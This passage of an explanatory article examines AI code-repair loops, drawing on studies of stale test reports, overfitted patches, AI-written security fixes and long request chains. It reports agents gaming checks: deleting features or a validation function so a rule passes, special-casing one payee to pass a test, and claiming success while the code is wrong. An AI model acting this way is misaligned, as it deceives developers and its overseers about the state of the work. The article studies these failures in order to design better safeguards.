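| Notice of pass or fail only | 0 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 |

One function had to decode text by shifting each letter 4 places, but an earlier version had shifted it 12. When the 7B model received the report on that earlier version, it changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The 14B model did not make this mistake, but it broke correct programs in more of the other tasks than the 7B model did.

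For the 14B model, the difference between old and current results was statistically significant, but the difference between old results and irrelevant text was not. Some of the damage may therefore have come from putting a long, unhelpful passage in the prompt. The 7B model was recorded as breaking five programs with current results because it replied that it was done and sent no code, and the tool treated each reply as a broken revision.

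The proposed remedy is to attach a hash to every report. A hash is a short code computed from the exact text of the program. If the hash does not match the current program, the program has changed since the report was made, so the tool discards the report and runs the tests again. Gao and colleagues tested this with two other safeguards. The tool kept the last version that had passed, and it accepted a revision only if the revision also passed an extra set of tests.

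In 540 runs with the 7B model, the number of correct programs that ended up wrong fell from 13 of 135 to 0 with the safeguards, but the number of faulty programs repaired also fell, from 100 of 135 to 93. All 13 of the broken programs came from three tasks, so the improvement could be due to chance. The safeguards also failed the test that the researchers had set in advance, because the data could not rule out a drop of more than five percentage points in the share of programs that were completed and correct. The experiment tested all the safeguards together, so it cannot show how much the hashes contributed. A report with a matching hash belongs to the current program but may still be wrong.

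A model's statement that it has finished is much less reliable than a current test result. Gao and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 900 runs if the loop had stopped whenever the model declared success. The loop would have accepted nearly every run, and 29.5% of the accepted programs would have been wrong. Requiring the visible tests to pass as well would have reduced that share to 2.4%.

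### Deleting the code that breaks the rule

Agents can also satisfy a check by deleting code. In Wynter's experiment with planted defects, they often removed the new feature along with the defect. The checker, CodeAssure, normally warns the agent if a file added by the pull request has disappeared. Wynter ran the experiment with and without that warning, and also without any of the checker's findings. The table shows how often each model removed the feature, out of 125 runs.

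| Model | No findings | Findings, no deletion warning | Findings and deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The warning largely stopped the deletions, while better information about the defect did not reliably do so. The warning also raised the repair rate, counting only code that compiled and kept its feature, from 54% to 69% for Haiku, from 70% to 90% for Sonnet and from 85% to 93% for Fable, though the gain for Fable was not statistically significant. It increased the cost per change by 13–42%.

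Deleting the files fit the agents' literal instructions, which were to fix any problems that the pull request introduced, because the defect was usually in a file that the pull request had added. But a developer who asked for a feature is unlikely to accept its removal as a repair. Counting every case where the defect was gone as a repair would have given Fable without findings a score of 80% instead of 45%, and would have ranked it above Sonnet, which repaired slightly more.

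A warning about missing files does not catch deletions inside a file. Wynter inspected 851 apparent repairs and found 21 in which the agent had kept the file but removed a function that checked incoming data. The function relied on an import that broke an architecture rule, so deleting it satisfied the rule but left the data unchecked.

A model could satisfy even the strictest sanctions rule for the refund service by deleting the line that calls `pay`. The rule only forbids payments made without a sanctions check, so a program that makes no payments complies with it.

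### A patch for one payee

A model can also write a patch that fits the test and nothing else. Suppose the failed test for version B sends a refund of 100 to a listed payee called Blocked Ltd. This patch passes it:

```
def refund(customer, payee, amount):
    if payee == "Blocked Ltd":
        raise Refused("sanctions")
    if paid_today(customer) + amount > 500:
        raise Refused("daily limit")
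    pay(payee, amount)
    record(customer, amount)
```

The program still pays everyone else on the sanctions list and still never calls the sanctions function. Testing a refund to a second listed payee would show that the patch fails. The table compares this patch with three others, assuming that each test checks only whether the payee receives money and that `refuse_if_sanctioned` reads the list each time it runs.

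| Patch to version B | Blocked Ltd | Second listed payee | Payee added to the list during the test | Ordinary refund of 100 | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses Blocked Ltd by name | Passes | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes | **Reports a fault** |
| Copies today's list into `refund` | Passes | Passes | **Fails** | Passes | **Reports a fault** |
| Deletes the call to `pay` | Passes | Passes | Passes | **Fails** | Accepts |
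| Calls `refuse_if_sanctioned(payee)` first | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Accepts |

The structural rule catches both patches that copy names, and the ordinary refund catches the deletion. Neither is enough by itself.

If the loop reports the failure for the second payee, the model can add that name too. A developer therefore needs some tests whose results the model never receives, or tests that choose a different payee each time. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem as test overfitting, in which repaired code passes the tests available during repair but fails hidden ones. An acceptance rule that counts only visible errors will accept such patches, and a rule of this kind accepted harmful changes in Akhtyamov's compliance simulation.

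A current model would probably not write such a crude patch in so short a program, where the correct repair is just as easy. Other bad patches look more reasonable. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a program that reads position messages from a device and needed one check that enough data remained before reading a status field. The model added six checks, one of which made the program skip the time field when a message was cut short. The program then read part of the time as the status and produced a wrong position record. The test suite passed because it contained no such message.

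Some benchmarks now check for such errors by testing patches more widely. Meta (2025) built AutoPatchBench from C and C++ bugs found by fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. The benchmark fuzzes each patched program again and uses differential testing, which compares how two versions of a program behave. A similar test of the refund service could generate many payees, both listed and unlisted, and compare the results with the list.

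### Patches for six real vulnerabilities

Security patches are especially likely to pass a check without fixing the flaw, because a demonstration of an attack usually shows only one way to exploit it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Linux, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

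Mierczuk and colleagues work for 1Password, which sells security software and used the study to launch its new research group. The company stands to gain commercially when people worry about software security, which is a reason for some caution, although it also released the patches and the testing tool.

Each model made 540 attempts at each vulnerability, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. The model either wrote a patch in one pass, revised its patch with a validator's help, or explored the problem freely. The prompts varied in how complete and accurate their information was. Sometimes the model could also run a script that reproduced the attack to check whether its patch had stopped it.

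The table gives the results for 6,080 attempts from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which excluded another 400 in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else for the worse | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
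| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

These figures pool all three ways of working, so they do not show how much validator-assisted repair helped. They also include results from prompts with deliberately wrong advice.

The models often added guard code that passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows of the table were fragile in this way. The vulnerability in Spring AI, a software framework, let an attacker's input reach an expression evaluator that could run code. Both models often altered certain characters in the input so that the known attack no longer worked. A different input might still get past this filter, so a sound fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

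Underhill (2026) notes in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that the models also tended to patch the path in the demonstration and miss similar paths elsewhere. Underhill reports a fix rate of 65.0% with accurate guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. This measure evidently counts more patches as successes than the one behind the 26.0% figure. Still, the comparison suggests that a repair loop does better with no diagnosis than with a confident but wrong one.

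The exact percentages are less reliable than the examples because the two models being tested also graded the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique, cites the paper's own finding that the automatic grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. For one Linux vulnerability, 248 of 783 patches contained a known bug, and the graders caught it in 24 of those. The graders used the Linux maintainers' first fix as their reference, and that fix had contained the same bug. Missing such bugs would make the models look better than they were.

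Graders can also be too strict. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) evaluated five models and corrected five security tests that had rejected valid fixes. Each model's success rate then rose by 3 to 7 percentage points.

The 1Password results may not apply to current models or to simpler flaws. The researchers chose complex vulnerabilities, and 1Password acknowledges that the limits they set may have held the agents back. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study did not include newer models with stronger security skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos. The study also did not compare the agents with human developers working on the same flaws. It shows that a patch can stop a demonstrated attack and remain unsafe, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens today.

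### Security repairs that stop a program working

A repair can remove a vulnerability but break the program's ordinary behaviour. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on tasks from two security benchmarks, CWEval and SecCodeBench. It kept only tasks where the model had written working but insecure code at least once in five attempts. In ordinary repair, a scanner checked the finished program against security rules, and the model rewrote the program if the scanner flagged a fault. The paper's own system, also called SecReason, scans the draft code in the model's reasoning and inserts a warning before the model gives its answer.

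The table gives percentages of runs, with five runs per task.

| Model and benchmark | Secure and working: no repair / ordinary repair / SecReason | Not working: no repair / ordinary repair / SecReason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, CWEval | 14.4 / 84.6 / 88.2 | 6.7 / 13.8 / 10.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B, CWEval | 4.5 / 96.1 / 98.1 | 3.2 / 3.2 / 1.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, SecCodeBench | 10.8 / 67.2 / 72.8 | 9.2 / 28.2 / 24.1 |
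| Gemma 4 26B, SecCodeBench | 8.6 / 77.3 / 81.4 | 2.3 / 21.8 / 17.7 |

Repair was worthwhile on these tasks because far more programs ended up both secure and working. But on SecCodeBench it also left many more programs that did not work. A loop that checked only security would have accepted most of these broken programs, and a developer who counted only the remaining vulnerabilities would not have noticed the increase.

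Han and colleagues examined all 110 programs that failed to work after SecReason's warnings. In 67 cases the code did not compile, usually because the model called a library function missing from the available version. Another 31 compiled but contained faulty security code, including input checks so strict that they rejected legitimate requests. In the other 12, the model reached the token limit before giving an answer. A compiler would expose most of these failures, and a further repair round might fix them. Detecting the overly strict input checks would require tests with legitimate requests.

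The high success rates depend on security rules that fitted the tasks unusually well. An AI agent wrote the rules from insecure programs that the same two models had produced for the same tasks. Rules written from half of the tasks caught 97.0% of the insecure programs in that half but 7.0% in the other half. With standard public rules, SecReason produced secure, working code in 27.7% of runs for Qwen and 23.2% for Gemma, because most insecure programs triggered no warning.

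False alarms can lead models to break secure code. The researchers took 15 tasks that the models already solved securely and added rules that flagged something every correct solution needs, such as any call to a hashing library in a task about hashing. With ordinary repair, the number of programs that did not work rose from 4 to 11 of 75 for Qwen and from 0 to 8 of 75 for Gemma. With SecReason, it stayed at 2 for Qwen and rose from 1 to 4 for Gemma.

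The timing of the warning may explain the difference. Han and colleagues examined cases where a false alarm arrived after the program was finished, and in 75% of them the models accepted it and tried to remove harmless code. When the false alarm arrived during the models' reasoning, they explicitly rejected it in 45% of cases, and in another 38% they checked the suggested fix against their plan before acting on it.

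## Choosing between another repair round, a fresh attempt and a redesign

A repair loop can leave a fault in the program because no check caught it or because the rounds ran out. The fault does more harm when an agent keeps working on the same code. Suppose an agent delivers version C of the refund service on Monday, and on Tuesday the developer asks for a page that shows each customer how much of the daily limit remains. The page needs a running total that the program never stored. If the developer relies on self-correction, the agent has to notice this mistake itself, after already missing it once.

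### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built a benchmark, BOBA-Bench, to measure how agents cope with this. It has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request asks for a change the project's developers had made. A model wrote the request's description from tests the developers had added, which the agent never saw. Ten models worked through the chains as coding agents. Each request started a new conversation, with the code as the agent had left it after the previous request. The agent never learned whether a request had passed, and the chain continued either way.

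On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. A chain counts as complete if the code left after request 20 passes every hidden test, so one remaining fault fails the chain even if the rest of the work is correct. Faults that an agent introduced and later repaired do not count against it. In just under 40% of chains, the agent got every request right the first time and broke nothing.

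Much of the fall from 95% is simple arithmetic. If each request had an independent 95% chance of passing, the chance that all 20 pass would be

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

That is close to the stricter result, so the agents may not have got much worse as the chains went on. In chains with no faults so far, they introduced one on 1.9–5.8% of the first five requests and 3.5–7.4% of the last five, depending on the model.

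In the study, agents completed 66–84% of the requests inside chains, but a request counted as incomplete if an older fault was still present. Only 8.6% of requests introduced a new failure.

Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again. New failures were about twice as common on code that already contained a fault, but this exaggerates the fault's effect because hard requests tend to come one after another. Cuadron and Gupta therefore gave three models the same requests again, starting from the developers' correct code. The table shows the percentage of next requests that failed their own tests.

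| Model | On the developers' correct code | After the agent's own unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6 | 25.0 |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the differences for the other two models are larger than chance would explain. Who wrote the code mattered much less. When the earlier work had passed its hidden tests, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers', with a gap of less than 4 points for every model.

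One chain shows how a mistake of this kind starts. For request 8, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly implemented three decorators, labels that turn a Python function into a command. Request 9 was for decorators that could be stacked on one function. The agent, in a new conversation, saw that the existing decorators were only one commit old, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 began failing and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

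In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the code passed every test for the new request but broke earlier behaviour. Accepting code based only on the new tests would miss all of these failures.

A model also sorted the 4,787 failed requests by cause. In about 7%, the new code was correct but the tested path never reached it, which is similar to an unwired stage. A second model re-ran the doubtful cases and attributed about 17% of all failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or contradicted it. The completion rates may therefore be somewhat too low, although some other model or attempt had passed nearly all of the doubtful requests.

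### What an outside failure message adds

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but in 59% of the requests that failed their own hidden tests, the agent had submitted after a clean test run. As reviewers, the models were right only 53% of the time. Seven of the ten accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

Cuadron and Gupta then added an outside check. If a hidden test failed after any of the first 19 requests, the agent received that request again with a message that verification had failed, and had one round to repair the code before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. This gain is the combined effect of all the messages an agent received, up to 19 in a chain.

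The table shows the percentage of chains completed by six of the models. In the last column, a chain counts as completed if at least one of eight separate attempts completed it without feedback.

| Model | No feedback, one attempt | Failure messages, one attempt | No feedback, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 83.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1 | 53.9 | 63.9 |
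| GLM-5.3 | 46.4 | 68.6 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7 | 46.8 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 68.2 |
| Average of all ten | 50.6 | 59.4 | 70.5 |

The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models the gain could be due to chance. The repair rounds also raised the share of chains in which a passing test later failed by 3 to 9 points, perhaps because each repair began in a new conversation, without the history of the original work.

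The last column is an upper limit for resampling. To reach it, a developer would need eight complete attempts and a check good enough to pick the right one, and could have used the same check to guide repairs.

The message can still help if it is sometimes wrong. In a variant with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but wrongly rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain.

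### What to do when a loop stalls

When several rounds have failed, a developer can run another round with better feedback, sample a new solution, replace the faulty component, correct the specification and regenerate the code, or ask a person. Experiments rarely test all of these options on the same failures, so the table is based partly on experimental results and partly on reasoning.

| What the loop shows | What it favours |
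|---|---|
| New failures replace old ones, and the program gets further each time | Another round |
| The same test keeps failing, and the message leaves out what it expected | Another round with better feedback |
| The model returns an identical or nearly identical program | A fresh attempt that does not include the old program |
| Every fix breaks another test | Replacing the component |
| Fresh attempts all make the same mistake | Correcting the specification and regenerating |
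| A requirement has no check | Writing the check before any repair |
| Two requirements conflict, or nobody has specified the right result | Asking a person |

Better feedback usually helps more than extra rounds. Cuadron and Gupta compared the bare failure message with one that named the failing tests. With the names, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failed requests in one round. With the bare message, it repaired 16.8% in one round and 28.8% in four. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 37.1% in one round with the names, compared with 12.6% in one round and 14.4% in four with the bare message. However, about 12% of rounds with the names made a passing test fail, compared with 5–7% of rounds with the bare message.

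If a repair round returns an identical program, that is a good reason to resample, because the feedback is no longer changing the model's output. A fresh attempt has to leave out the old program, not just start a new conversation. Three models that continued from the same broken code in a new conversation, with no failure message, did no better on the next request than they did in the old conversation. Leaving out the old program loses little work if it is a single function, but a great deal if it is a project with 19 finished requests. In a large project, the sensible compromise is usually to discard only the failed change and keep the last version that passed.

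When a fix keeps breaking another test, the edits may be careless, in which case the remedy is to show the model both tests at once. The component may also have a form that cannot pass both. To tell which, a developer can look for two cases that give the component the same input but need different answers, as the two refunds of 300 do in version C. If such a pair exists, further edits to the same rule won't help. Akhtyamov's compliance simulation switched to replacement after three cycles without an accepted local edit. That rule is easier to automate, but three failed cycles are weaker evidence that local edits cannot work.

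If no check covers a requirement, violations of it go unreported and never stall the repair loop. The developer has to find unchecked requirements by going through the specification and asking, for each rule, which check would fail if the program ignored it.

### Correcting the specification and regenerating

If a model has misunderstood what the program should do, it may be better to correct the description before changing the code. Two systems from 2026 do this in different ways, and both repaired more programs than the methods they were compared with.

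VibeRepair, which Zhu, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair*, present, works without a specification from the developer:

1. A model describes the faulty function in ordinary language, including its purpose, inputs, outputs and step-by-step behaviour. This description contains the fault.
2. The model compares the description with the failing tests, infers what the function should do, and corrects the description.
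3. It writes new code from the corrected description.
4. If tests still fail, the model revises the description again. If this ordinary process does not succeed, the system adds program analysis and examples of similar past fixes.

One test case is a function that splits command-line options such as `--foo=bar` at the equals sign. It should first check that `--foo` is a valid option, but doesn't. A model that edited the code directly changed some details of the text handling over several attempts but never added the check. VibeRepair's first corrected description was also wrong, because it treated everything after an unknown option as ordinary text. A failing test exposed this, and the program written from the second description passed.

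VibeRepair correctly repaired 174 bugs in version 1.2 of Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, 28 more than the best competing system. On version 2.0 it repaired 178, or 33 more. Defects4J has been public for years, so some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data, but Zhu and colleagues also report good results on bugs collected after the models were trained.

The method can recover a requirement only if the old code or a failing test contains some trace of it. Given version C and the failed pair of refunds, the model would have to guess the daily limit from one example, because nothing in the code refers to a total. If there is a written specification, it should therefore go into the prompt too.

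DualFix, the system described in *From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli and colleagues, 2026), instead rewrites the developer's task description. After a failure, one model rewrites the description using the first failed test, and the code-writing model starts again from the new text. If that fails too, the system returns to the original description and applies a short list of general rewriting rules, such as putting mathematical symbols into plain English. The rules may clarify the text but not add requirements. The table gives the percentage of failed programs that each method fixed on two sets of programming problems.

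| Model | LiveCodeBench: self-repair / rules alone / DualFix | APPS: self-repair / rules alone / DualFix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 4.6 / 11.9 / 20.1 | 2.2 / 8.2 / 11.6 |
| Codestral 22B | 7.9 / 21.6 / 25.8 | 5.9 / 13.8 / 17.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 / 36.1 / 44.4 | 20.4 / 27.8 / 30.6 |

DualFix had up to two attempts and self-repair only one, so part of its lead could come from the extra attempt. The rules alone had a single attempt and used no error message, yet they did better than self-repair with every model. This suggests that some failures come from the wording of the task. In one example, three rounds of error-based rewriting failed, but the model succeeded once the rules turned a formula into plain language.

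The comparison leaves out an ordinary fresh attempt from the unchanged description, which is a serious gap. Rewriting also discards the failed program, and Verma found that small models did better when they were not shown the old program. The self-repair prompt included an instruction to preserve the program's structure unless the algorithm was fundamentally wrong, which may have discouraged larger changes. For the two smaller models, 67–83% of the failures remained unsolved under every method.

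Akli and colleagues describe the usual failure of error feedback as a deadlock, in which the model keeps making similar mistakes because it cannot connect the error with the behaviour the task requires. These repeated mistakes are the best sign that a clearer task description might help. If the description omits a rule or includes a wrong one, rewording it cannot supply the right answer.

### When to stop and ask a person

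A repair loop needs a way to hand a problem over before it wastes many rounds. In *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Chen and Cheng (2026) propose that the loop halt and a person take over if the number of violations reported by the system's checks has not fallen for three consecutive rounds. The loop also halts before writing any code if the model cannot interpret the specification.

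Other features also keep the violation count meaningful. The checks are fixed programs, and no language model judges whether code passes. Every round reruns the earlier checks, so a repair that breaks something else adds to the count. The specification cannot change while the loop runs. The model may draft a change to a check, but only a person can approve it, so the model cannot reach zero violations by weakening the check.

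The evidence for this design comes from one system, a tool for managing software projects that Chen and Cheng built themselves. They rebuilt its server code from empty folders several times, using 64 specifications, about 1,300 generated tests and 28 mandatory checks. This shows that the design is workable, but one project cannot show whether the stopping rule's limit of three rounds is better than two or five, or how many halted loops would have recovered with more time.

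The rule can also give the wrong result. A useful repair may expose several hidden faults and raise the count, as probably happened in Jouini's Terraform tests. And if each round is compared only with the one before, a loop that alternates between four and five violations never goes three rounds without a fall. Comparing each round with the lowest count so far would catch that loop. Recording which checks fail, as well as how many, would show whether the count rose because the repair broke something or because the program got further.

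Chen and Cheng also have a rule for faults that all the checks missed. Someone must add a check, repair an existing one, or record a decision about how else to cover that kind of fault. For version B, this would mean correcting the one missing call and also adding a check that would have caught it.

### The three refund services

The three faulty versions call for different choices, and the first test that turns green is not enough evidence to accept any of them.

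| Version | First choice | Reason to change course | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (limit of 5,000) | Another round, with the failed refund of 501 | The model returns the same program: resample | A daily total of exactly 500 goes through and 501 does not, in one refund or several |
| B (never calls its sanctions check) | Write the missing check, then run another round | The model keeps editing the sanctions function: report the missing call directly | Refunds to listed payees that the model has not seen fail, ordinary refunds go through, and the structural rule accepts every path to `pay` |
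| C (no daily total) | Replace the part that enforces the limit | The specification does not settle a case: ask a person | The pair of refunds passes, and so do the four tests below |

Only Version A suits an ordinary repair loop. The exact boundary matters because a model could change 5,000 to 500 and also change `>` to `>=`, which would wrongly refuse a total of 500.

Once version B has a check, one repair round should be enough if the check's message identifies the missing call. A fresh attempt would also be reasonable for a program this short, but it could leave out the call again, so it needs the same check.

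For version C, the model needs the full specification and permission to add storage. It may also need an answer from the developer, because the specification limits a customer's total "for the day" without defining a day. If a customer receives a refund of 300 at 11:50 p.m. and asks for 300 more at 12:10 a.m., the second refund is allowed if "day" means a calendar day but not if it means a rolling 24 hours. More repair rounds cannot determine which meaning the developer intended, and a model that writes both the code and the tests may choose one without telling anyone.

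Assuming a calendar day, these tests cover mistakes that the original pair of refunds would miss:

| Test | Correct result | Faulty repair that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 today and 300 tomorrow | Both go through | A total that never resets |
| 300 to each of two customers | Both go through | One total shared by all customers |
| 300, then 300, then 200 on one day | Only the second is refused | A total that includes refused refunds |
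| Two requests for 300 at the same moment | One goes through | A total that the program updates too late |

The last case affects even the correct version of `refund` given at the start, which reads the total before it pays and records the refund afterwards. Unless something outside the function makes the requests run one at a time, both can read a total of zero and go through. A test may need many runs to catch this, so the developer should also check in the code that nothing can read the total between the comparison and the update.
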